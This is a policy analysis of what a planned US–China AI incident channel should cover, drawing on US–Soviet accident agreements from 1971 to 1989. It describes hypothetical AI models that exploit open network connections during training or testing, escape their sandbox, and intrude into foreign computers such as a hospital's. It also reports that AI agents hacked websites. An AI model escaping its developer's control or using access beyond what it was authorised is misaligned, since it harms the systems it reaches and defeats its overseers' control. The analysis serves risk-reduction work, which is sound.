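# Which AI incidents a US–China consultation channel should cover

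## What the United States and China have agreed, and what they left undefined

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments announced the agreement within a day of each other, but neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote the next morning that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what notices each side would give. The Arabic-language outlet Arab48, in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), noted that the American announcement also omitted how the channel would operate and which agencies would run it.

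The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, on what an incident might be: a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. These examples show why the missing definition matters, because different officials would handle each one. A government whose company has had a model stolen may not want to tell the country it suspects. An intrusion looks like an attack until someone explains it, and a market crash is mostly a matter for financial regulators. If officials have to argue during an event about whether it counts as an incident, they lose the hours when a warning is useful.

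### Notices, questions and checks

An incident channel is a standing line between two governments for telling each other about AI incidents. The simplest message is a notification that a defined event has happened or is about to happen. Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new model, and the model breaks into an American hospital's computers. In a short notification, Beijing might tell Washington that the intrusion came from a test and that the company has stopped it, list the network addresses involved, and name an official to call.

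Consultation is the two-way exchange around such notices. Washington asks whether any copy of the model is still running, Beijing answers, and some weeks later officials from both sides review what went wrong. Verification means checking a statement without relying on the other side's word, such as by examining the company's logs or sending inspectors. The September announcements contain nothing on verification. A channel can work without it, since the hospital's own records would show whether the intrusion had stopped, though not whether it had been an accident.

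Drafters have to define the channel's remit (the subjects it may deal with), its trigger (the kind of event that calls for a notice) and its threshold (how serious such an event must be before a notice is due). A subject can be within the remit without requiring a notice. For example, officials might be free to discuss stolen models over the channel but owe each other a notice only when an AI system has escaped its developer's control, and then only if it has reached computers in the other country.

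The two governments have written only of a "communication channel", which could mean either a leaders' hotline or a technical channel. Much of the press has called it a hotline, and Berkowitz mentions the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone". A leaders' hotline connects heads of state or their immediate staff, so the person who answers can give orders to the whole government. It suits rare events, because a president who calls about a minor software fault will have more trouble getting attention the next time. A technical channel connects officials who can read a log file and know which company to call. They can send a short factual notice at any hour without anyone taking it for a political signal, and they can report near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not.

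Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend something closer to the technical kind. They propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing have kept such talks going when the meetings were regular, the scope stayed narrow and both sides saw some practical or strategic value in attending. They also want the channel in place before a crisis, which is a reason to settle its scope early, while no particular accident is in dispute.

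### How a model can cause an accident before its release

A training run is the computation in which a model learns. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the training software adjusts step by step. In the early stages, the model predicts missing pieces of stored text. Its predictions go only to a scoring program, so it can do little damage.

Later the developer sets the model tasks such as repairing a program, finding a document on the web or breaking into a practice server. The model attempts each task many times, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well, a process called reinforcement learning. The tools are ordinary software and the model's commands take effect on real machines, so developers confine the work to a sandbox, a computing environment closed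 off from everything else. But some tasks need network access, perhaps to install software or look something up, and every permitted connection is a possible way out. A model that learns only from its score may find a way to score well by using a connection that nobody meant to leave open. Testing before release carries the same danger, especially when the testers are measuring how well the model can hack.

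A training-run incident is an unintended event during a model's training or pre-release testing that harms or could harm others. It does not have to involve loss of control, where an AI system acts outside what its developer authorised and the developer cannot promptly stop it. For example, an engineer may notice a stray connection during training and shut it down within a minute.

Such an incident is hard for the affected government to interpret. The model may have no public name, and its developer may not have told its own government that the model exists. The victim has only the traces of an intrusion, and an escaped test can look much like the work of an intelligence service. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The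 Straits Times, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### The talks from 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US export controls on AI chips.

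The choice of delegations is more useful to someone designing a channel, because it bears on who would answer a call. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from the science ministry and other agencies. Geopolitechs, an outside observer, infers from the attendance list that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of risk. A regional desk at a foreign ministry can pass on a message about a runaway model, but it would need help from elsewhere to answer a technical question about one.

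The Geneva arrangement did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed it. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing ahead of the new round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It is a statement of principle about one kind of decision, and it does not identify any events that either side would have to report or set up a channel for reporting them.

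Xiao (2026) observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without an official AI dialogue. On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing that month, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not yet made a formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models from "non-state actors", meaning groups that no government directs.

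### The two texts of September 2026

The White House published a fact sheet on the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on Friday 25 September. The Chinese government published its account in English the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reprints the AI passages of both, which match almost clause for clause. Each describes a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in the autumn, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

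The next exchange was to take place "by" November according to the American version and "in" November according to the Chinese one. The White House called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", and reported that the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new name because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake".

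The difference in terms should not affect scope, because the White House uses "SI" to mean what others call "AI". But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. If a legal text left the term undefined, an official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that no such system had been involved. A one-sentence definition would rule out that argument.

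Both texts list the dialogue and the channel separately and do not connect them. They leave open whether a government with questions about a notice would send them over the channel or raise them at the next session of the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. This separate agreement suggests that they did not intend the AI channel for encounters between their armed forces, although neither text excludes such encounters.

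*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports remarks on AI by both presidents, and neither asked for limits on the technology in these remarks. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China's position was the same. Xi, speaking at the White House, called for AI to remain "always under human control". A channel that does not require either country to slow down is compatible with both positions.

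### How American officials have described an incident

The texts give no definition, so Bessent's public statements are the best available evidence of intent, and his descriptions have shifted. Before the summit, ABC News reported an American proposal for a notification system covering AI incidents that could threaten national security (*Bessent*, 2026). Arab48 reported that he named two risks from the same preparatory talks: AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways, and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

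Bessent gave his fullest statement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the official text quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного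 интеллекта* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) gives the same description in English.

The table compares these wordings with the official one. The two right-hand columns are interpretations, since no official has said what the words include.

| Date (2026) | Wording | Events it would take in | Events it would miss or leave in doubt |
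|---|---|---|---|
| May | Keeping models from non-state actors (Geopolitechs) | Theft or leak of a model's weights | Accidents with a model still in its developer's hands |
| September, before the summit | Incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News) | Grave events of any cause, deliberate attacks included | Accidents that hurt only private firms |
| September, before the summit | Uncontrolled agents; cyberattacks by non-state actors (Arab48) | Loss of control; criminal misuse | Operations by states; harm outside computer networks |
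| 25–26 September | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews) | Anything | Nothing |
| 10 November | Serious incidents involving the notifying country's own models (Report) | Accidents and misuse traced to a national developer | Models of unknown origin; altered copies |

The November wording is the most useful to a drafter because it would have each government report on its own country's models. Each government can get the facts about those models and would not have to accuse the other of anything. The wording fits the hospital case well if the developer tells its government in time.

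A duty to report on one's own models also leaves gaps. The victim is often the first to notice an intrusion, but the duty gives the victim's government no agreed way to ask whether the other country's model was involved. The phrase "its own models" is also ambiguous. A Chinese company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and a criminal in a third country may alter a copy and use it to attack an American bank. It is unclear whether Beijing would then have to notify Washington. It is also unclear whether unreleased models count, although Bessent's interest in testing before release suggests that he would not rule them out. He did not specify how severe an incident must be to count as "serious".

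### Shenzhen and the position in late November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent afterwards described to CNBC an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff (2026) prints his account with one from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The Chinese wording, as Rediff quotes it, does not mention military decisions.

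If Beijing confirmed Bessent's version, the commitment would go well beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. For now it rests on one American official's recollection in a television interview. It concerns how armed forces may use AI rather than a duty to notify, so it would affect the channel only if the two sides decided that breaches should be reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

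Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By 25 November, no list of contact points, staffing plan or alert threshold from either government had become public.

It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" in the September texts to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had expected that meeting to advance the dialogue. If the hour in Shenzhen was the entire exchange, AI had to share it with many other topics. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump's opening remarks alone covered Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers.

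In his speech of 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were creating. The two leaders' next chance to settle its terms is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where observers expect Trump and Xi to meet again, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

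## How US–Soviet agreements defined the incidents they covered

If Trump and Xi take up the channel's terms in Miami, their officials will need to define an incident, and they can draw on older definitions. Between 1971 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded five agreements on accidents and dangerous encounters involving their armed forces. Each time, the negotiators had to decide which events should oblige one side to contact the other. Their answers differed because a damaged nuclear weapon, a near collision at sea and a missile test call for different warnings.

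### Nuclear accidents and false alarms, 1971

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where the two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. According to the history that the U.S. Department of State published with the agreement's text, both delegations showed early in the talks that they were worried about war by accident. They set up one working group on exchanging information during a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The governments signed the results on 30 September 1971, while the weapons talks continued.

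The agreement contains four separate duties. Under Article 2, each government must immediately notify the other of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. For example, the United States would have to warn the Soviet Union at once if an American bomber crashed near the Soviet coast with a nuclear bomb that might detonate, and if the Soviets might mistake the explosion for an attack. The United States would also have to make every effort to disarm or destroy the bomb without causing damage. No notice would be required for a fire at a storage site in the middle of the United States that threatened a detonation but created no risk of war.

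Article 3 deals with false alarms. A government must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications. The same condition about a risk of nuclear war applies. The duty falls on the government that detects the objects or apparent interference, even though it did not cause them and may not know whether the other side did.

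Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the direction of the other country, whether or not the launch is dangerous. It sets no minimum notice period. It does not cover missiles that land inside the launching country or fly out to sea in another direction.

Article 5 covers other situations involving "unexplained nuclear incidents". Each government must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. It may also inform the other government, or ask it for information, when it thinks doing so would help avert nuclear war.

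None of these articles specifies what a notice must contain. Article 6 reserves the hotline mainly for urgent messages and lets the governments send others by any means, including through diplomats. Article 1 leaves each government to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". The two countries could therefore agree to warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how to prevent them.

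The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of the text for someone drafting an AI channel. "Accidental" and "unauthorized" are conclusions about a cause, and investigators may need days to reach them. "Unexplained" describes what a government knows at the time, so an official can send a notice during the investigation. In the example of the American hospital, Beijing might learn that the intrusion came from a company's data centre before it knew whether a model, an employee or a thief was responsible. A channel that covered only "AI accidents" would let Beijing wait until it had ruled out the employee and the thief, whereas one that covered unexplained incidents in which an AI system may have been involved would require notice immediately.

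The clause makes an early warning possible, but the recipient still has to judge whether to believe it. A government that had ordered the intrusion could also call it unexplained, and its first notice would look the same.

Article 5 of the 1971 agreement also helps fill the gap in Bessent's description of the AI channel, because it allows the victim's government to ask questions too. It doesn't explicitly require the other side to answer, so a drafter who copied the article would probably want to add that requirement.

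### Rules for ships and aircraft, 1972 and 1973

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and the two countries' aircraft made threatening passes. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to the aircraft carrier *Essex* several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the quick agreement to the negotiators, who were naval staff discussing practical matters in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

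The agreement is mostly a list of rules for commanders. Ships must stay clear of one another and must not disrupt the other side's formations. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. In practice, an incident is an encounter in which somebody may have broken one of these rules, including a near miss in which nobody was hurt. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, requires a prompt report of anything that may have violated the "letter or spirit" of the agreement.

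The rules require ships that are watching other ships to stay "at a distance which avoids the risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*), but they set no fixed distance. The safe distance depends on the speed and size of the ships and on the weather. If the rules had set a limit in metres, a captain could have gone right up to it in a storm and claimed to be within the rules. But a fixed limit would also have made breaches easier to prove, whereas the flexible wording meant the two navies could disagree afterwards about what had been safe.

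The agreement barely covers submerged submarines. According to Pedrozo's paraphrase, surface ships exercising with a submerged submarine must show the proper signals. The Federation of American Scientists summarises this rule less exactly, as a duty to inform vessels when submarines are exercising near them. According to the U.S. Navy's instruction, the agreement covers submarines themselves only when they are on the surface. Submarines rely on staying hidden, and a signal would reveal them.

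Unreleased AI models present a similar problem, since a company may not want a foreign government to know that a model exists. Under a rule like the one for submarines, a notice about an escaped model could identify the computers it had reached and state whether it was still running, without describing the model's abilities or training.

The agreement treats planned hazards separately from incidents that have already happened. The two sides usually give three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as firing a missile into the sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They issue the warning in the ordinary bulletins for sailors and pilots, which close an area but need not identify the hazard. After an incident, the navies pass information through the naval attachés at their embassies.

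Under the U.S. Navy's instruction, commanders must promptly send a first message with positions, courses, speeds and any signals exchanged, without waiting to gather evidence, so that naval headquarters can discuss the encounter with the Russian attaché shortly afterwards. A full written report follows within 15 working days, and the instruction recommends including a chronology, video and a reconstruction on a chart. Commanders report alleged American violations as well as Russian ones. The instruction states that the exchanges with the attaché "are not diplomatic protests", which belong in diplomatic channels, so an officer can describe what happened without committing the government to an accusation.

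The 1973 protocol, which came out of the first annual review, extended part of this protection to civilian shipping by barring each side from simulating attacks on the other's non-military ships. The governments must tell such ships about the agreement, but according to the U.S. Navy's instruction, the ships do not have to take any specific action. The protocol therefore protects civilian ships without restricting what they do. Pedrozo considers this a serious flaw in proposals for a US–China version, because civilian agencies and private vessels carried out most of the Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009.

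The flaw would be greater in an AI channel, because a private company will usually own the system that causes an incident. Copying the naval agreement would protect the company's victims but would not give the company's government a reliable way to learn of the incident. An AI channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents to their own governments.

The agreement's annual review is what makes the channel two-way. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The *Harlan County*, an American landing ship, had gone to the Barents Sea that spring to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules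 on six occasions between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month.

A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the review. He warned that the Soviets could claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the two sides might then have to renegotiate it. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so this was the time to use it. The Americans went to Moscow, raised the *Harlan County* case and declined the usual lavish social programme. The Soviets were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

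### The evidence that incidents at sea fell

Pedrozo, the only one of these sources to give a count, writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and doesn't explain how the incidents were counted, so it is unclear whether the figures cover both navies' complaints or only American ones, and whether a close pass counted for as much as a collision.

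The Federation of American Scientists quotes US Navy Secretary John Lehman as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though he gave no numbers. Pedrozo adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident between the two navies. That deployment was a harder test than a quiet year would have been, because the two fleets were supporting opposing sides.

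It is harder to show that the agreement caused the fall. The two governments signed it at a summit where they also improved relations in other ways, and friendlier governments may give their captains more cautious orders. The number of incidents also depends on how often ships meet, which the count does not adjust for. The agreement may also have changed what officers regarded as an incident, since from 1972 they had a list of rules to compare encounters with. If so, the earlier and later figures may not be comparable.

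Pedrozo's claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour for forty years goes too far. The eight incidents Winkler describes took place within about two weeks in April 1980, and in 1988 ships of the two navies bumped in the Black Sea. The U.S. Naval Institute describes later cases, also while the agreement was in force. Russian jets repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, and in February 2017 a Russian jet came within 200 yards of the *Porter* at more than 500 knots. The navies still met that July to discuss such encounters, according to the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017). The agreement could help navies that wanted to avoid accidents, but it could not stop a government from using its pilots to intimidate.

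The most convincing evidence that the agreement reduced incidents concerns particular practices. Winkler quotes Lehman as saying in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American aircraft closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. This is one official's account, but it connects a discussion to a change of behaviour on each side, which an annual total cannot do. The agreement probably did reduce incidents, though nobody can say by how much.

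### Routine messages and missile tests, 1987 and 1988

In September 1987, the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with a dedicated satellite link for sending faxes. Friedersdorf (1988) transmitted the text to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter dated 8 March 1988*. Its first protocol requires the centres to carry only two kinds of notice: planned missile launches under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, and missile launches under the 1972 agreement. The text therefore created no new kind of incident. The list omits warnings of possible detonations and strange radar signals, and the hotline remained the main route for such urgent messages.

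Each government may also send other messages through the centres "as a display of good will". All messages are confidential unless the two sides agree otherwise. Their representatives meet at least once a year to discuss how the centres are working, and they can add to the list of required notices as the governments reach new agreements.

Even an office that handles only routine notices can add to a hotline, because the routine keeps people at their desks. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff test the line with human contact every two hours and sometimes send messages unrelated to any treaty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that the centres have proved their worth, though they concede that the centres' contribution to reducing risk is hard to measure. An AI channel reserved for catastrophes might carry no messages for years, and its first could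 reach someone who had never used the channel.

The governments soon added to the list. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes gaps in the earlier rules. The 1971 agreement covered only launches beyond national territory towards the other country. The 1972 agreement covered hazards on the high seas, but sailors and pilots might learn only that an area was closed. The Soviet Union could fire a single missile across Siberia without telling the United States.

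Under the 1988 agreement, each government must give notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, regardless of how serious the launch is. The notice goes through the centres at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. A White House statement from the day of signing explains that both sides periodically launched such missiles for testing, for training and to keep them reliable (Reagan Library, 1988). The other side's warning systems could mistake even a safe test for the start of an attack.

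A notice contains little else. For a submarine launch, the government need only give the launch area as a quarter of an ocean, or a sea or bay. It also decides how large to make the impact area. The notice remains valid for four days from the planned date, and the government does not have to report a delay within that period or a cancellation. It does not have to state the purpose of the launch or describe the payload. START I, a later treaty that the two countries signed in 1991, required them to share more technical detail, including the radio frequencies that carried data from a test missile.

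The agreement's history suggests that a notice rule is easier to conclude on its own. President Ronald Reagan proposed notices for all such launches in 1982, and negotiators then added the proposal to the draft of START. In mid-May 1988 the United States suggested signing it separately instead, and the two foreign ministers did so on 31 May. The separate agreement has also lasted. In 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers, but China Daily reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would keep sending launch notices. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls the agreement a model of technical risk reduction that can survive extreme political tension.

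Missile tests are the closest thing in these agreements to AI training and testing, since they too are deliberate trials that an outsider could mistake for an attack. The 1988 agreement requires a government to give advance notice of a launch, but not to send a second message if the missile goes off course. The 1971 agreement might then apply, if the other side's radar had detected an unidentified object or if the failure had become an "unexplained nuclear incident". If a US–China agreement copied only the 1988 rule, a government would have to report that a company was about to test a model's hacking skills, but not that the model had escaped.

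Armed forces launch few long-range missiles, and their governments decide when, whereas private companies train and test AI models continually, and their governments may not know the schedule. Advance notice could work for a small class of dangerous tests, but it would be of little use for training runs in general.

### Armed forces near each other, 1989

The naval agreement did not cover land borders or territorial waters. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the highest-ranking American officer, proposed a similar forum for encounters there. According to the U.S. Navy's instruction, a joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and identified the specific situations in which the two forces might harm each other. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four of them:

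- entry into the other country's territory by mistake or in an emergency;
- dangerous use of lasers;
- dangerous obstruction in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both sides have designated;
- dangerous interference with command and control networks, the systems through which commanders direct their forces.

The agreement applies only in peacetime and only when the two forces are operating near each other. It covers lasers, obstruction and interference if they could harm people or damage equipment. This threshold is far lower than the risk of nuclear war in the 1971 text, and neither text requires the harm to have happened.

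The people at the scene usually make the first contact. A unit that intends to use a potentially harmful laser near the other side's forces must try to notify them first. A crew that may stray over a border in an emergency must keep trying to reach the other side by radio, on frequencies listed in an annex. The two military commands also exchange "appropriate information" on incidents through the defence attachés, but the agreement sets no deadline and does not specify what the information must include.

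The agreement covers border crossings only when they happen in an emergency or through unintentional actions, so a deliberate incursion falls outside it. Under an agreed statement attached to the text, however, the procedures apply whether or not the country being entered knows the circumstances. Like the word "unexplained" in the 1971 agreement, this allows a response to begin before anyone knows the cause. The country's officers do not have to decide whether a pilot is lost or spying before they answer the radio. They can direct the aircraft to leave or to land at a particular place, and once it has landed they must look after the crew and protect the aircraft.

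The provision on command networks comes closest to covering an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces. This definition depends on the effect rather than the method, so it could include hacking, though the drafters were probably thinking of radio jamming. Forces that detect dangerous interference may inform the other side if they believe that side is responsible. If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must end the interference quickly.

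The 1989 agreement therefore makes it optional to report jamming but compulsory to stop it. It gives no reason, but a commander who complains of jamming also reveals that it is working. An AI channel would face the same difficulty, because a government may not want to admit that a foreign model has got into a power company's computers. Under a rule like the one from 1989, that government could choose whether to report the intrusion, and if it did, the other government would have to act on what it found.

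As it stands, the provision would not cover most AI incidents. It would not apply if a model reached an American military network from a Chinese company's data centre, because the company is not part of China's armed forces and its computers may be thousands of kilometres away. A drafter who borrowed the provision would have to remove both restrictions and replace "personnel and equipment" with a broader description of who or what could be harmed.

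### A commission for compliance

The two countries also had a standing body, the Standing Consultative Commission, that dealt mainly with limits on weapons. On 26 May 1972, the day after the navies' representatives signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Its preamble, reprinted in Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012), describes these limits as a substantial help in curbing an arms race. The commission considered questions about compliance with the treaty, such as whether one side had built something the treaty banned. The December 1972 memorandum that created the commission also put the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents in its remit.

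The forums for incidents also discussed broken rules. The naval reviews took up alleged violations every year, and compliance is the first item in the remit of the Joint Military Commission, which the 1989 agreement created. But these forums dealt with a different kind of obligation. A navy that admits to a reckless manoeuvre can give its captains new instructions and keep all its ships, as the Americans did when they changed how they approached Soviet bombers. A government has much more reason to deny that it built a forbidden radar, because it may have to tear the radar down if it admits the violation.

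The September 2026 texts contain no limits on AI models, so an AI channel would have no arms-control obligations to police. If the two countries later agreed on such limits, they would do better to keep compliance questions out of the channel, much as urgent notices under the 1971 agreement went over the hotline and not through the commission. Otherwise a company's report of an escaped model could become evidence that its government had permitted a forbidden system, and officials would have a reason to withhold the report.

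### The drafting choices

Negotiators can define an incident by what it might lead to or by what kind of event it is. Articles 2 and 3 of the 1971 agreement rely heavily on consequences, requiring notice only if an event could create a risk of nuclear war. Such a definition can cover accidents that nobody foresaw, but someone has to judge the risk within minutes, and that person usually works for the government with the most to lose by reporting. The 1988 rule requires notice of every launch of a listed missile, so a duty officer can apply it without judging the risk.

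Lists have gaps that can take a long time to close. Seventeen years passed between the first launch notices and a rule that covered every long-range launch, and missile technology changed slowly over that period. A list of AI incidents written in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two, so the drafters would need an easy way to amend it, like the provision for adding notices in the 1987 agreement.

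The 1989 agreement combines the two approaches by naming an activity and adding a modest test of possible harm. An AI agreement could do the same with a rule such as "a model has gained access to a computer outside its developer's control, and this could damage equipment or disrupt a service in the other country." An engineer could check the first part from the logs. The second part would still require judgement about ordinary damage, but not about the chance of a war.

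Governments can give advance notice of planned events, but they can report accidents only afterward. Advance notices are easy to send because nothing has gone wrong yet and nobody is to blame. Training-run incidents are unintended by definition, so a channel meant to cover them needs notices after the fact. The 1971 text requires these "immediately" but sets no deadline in hours. One way to combine speed with accuracy is the U.S. Navy's two-stage procedure, which has a short first report and a full one within 15 working days.

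Whether an agreement says a government "shall" or "may" give notice matters as much. Soviet and American negotiators made notices compulsory for a few clear or very grave events and optional for uncertain ones. The optional provisions let officials call without making a formal accusation, but they also let a government stay silent. If training-run incidents appeared only in an optional clause, governments might never report the ones that embarrassed them or their companies.

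### What the agreements leave out

The governments kept all five agreements narrow in similar ways. None limits the size of either side's forces or requires a government to prove why an event happened before it sends a notice. The last two columns of the table show the omissions that would cause the most trouble in an AI channel. A model may escape during research that no foreign government knows about, and the company developing it may have no obligations to the other country under any of these agreements.

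| Agreement | Force levels | Intent | Tests and research accidents | Private actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | No limits on weapons | Does not cover deliberate attacks; no duty to explain the cause later | Omits laboratory accidents with no possible detonation or risk of war, and launches that stay at home or head elsewhere | No duties for them, though a stolen weapon could count as "unexplained" |
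| Incidents at Sea, 1972, with the 1973 protocol | No limits on fleets or their weapons | Sets rules for conduct, whatever the motive | Omits accidents on land and the movements of submerged submarines | Protects civilian ships but requires no specific action from them |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | No limits; the centres only carry messages | No duty to give the purpose of a launch | Requires notices of planned launches only; anything else is voluntary | No role; governments run the centres |
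| Launch notifications, 1988 | No limit on the number of launches | No duty to give the purpose of a launch | Covers planned tests but not failures after launch | Omits private rocket launches |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | No limits on forces | Omits deliberate entry into territory | Omits accidents away from the other side's forces | Omits civilians, except those who work for the armed forces |

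## How US–China military channels have been used, and an accident between India and Pakistan

The Soviet and American navies continued their annual reviews even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States and China have had similar channels since 1998, but Chinese officials have several times declined to talk during the emergencies those channels were meant for. Better drafting could help prevent this in an AI channel if the problem was that the agreements didn't cover those emergencies, but it will help much less if Beijing simply did not want to talk.

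### Four channels between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a hotline between them at their 1997 summit in Washington. Clinton said it would make it easier for them to confer "at a moment's notice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). He did not limit the hotline to particular subjects.

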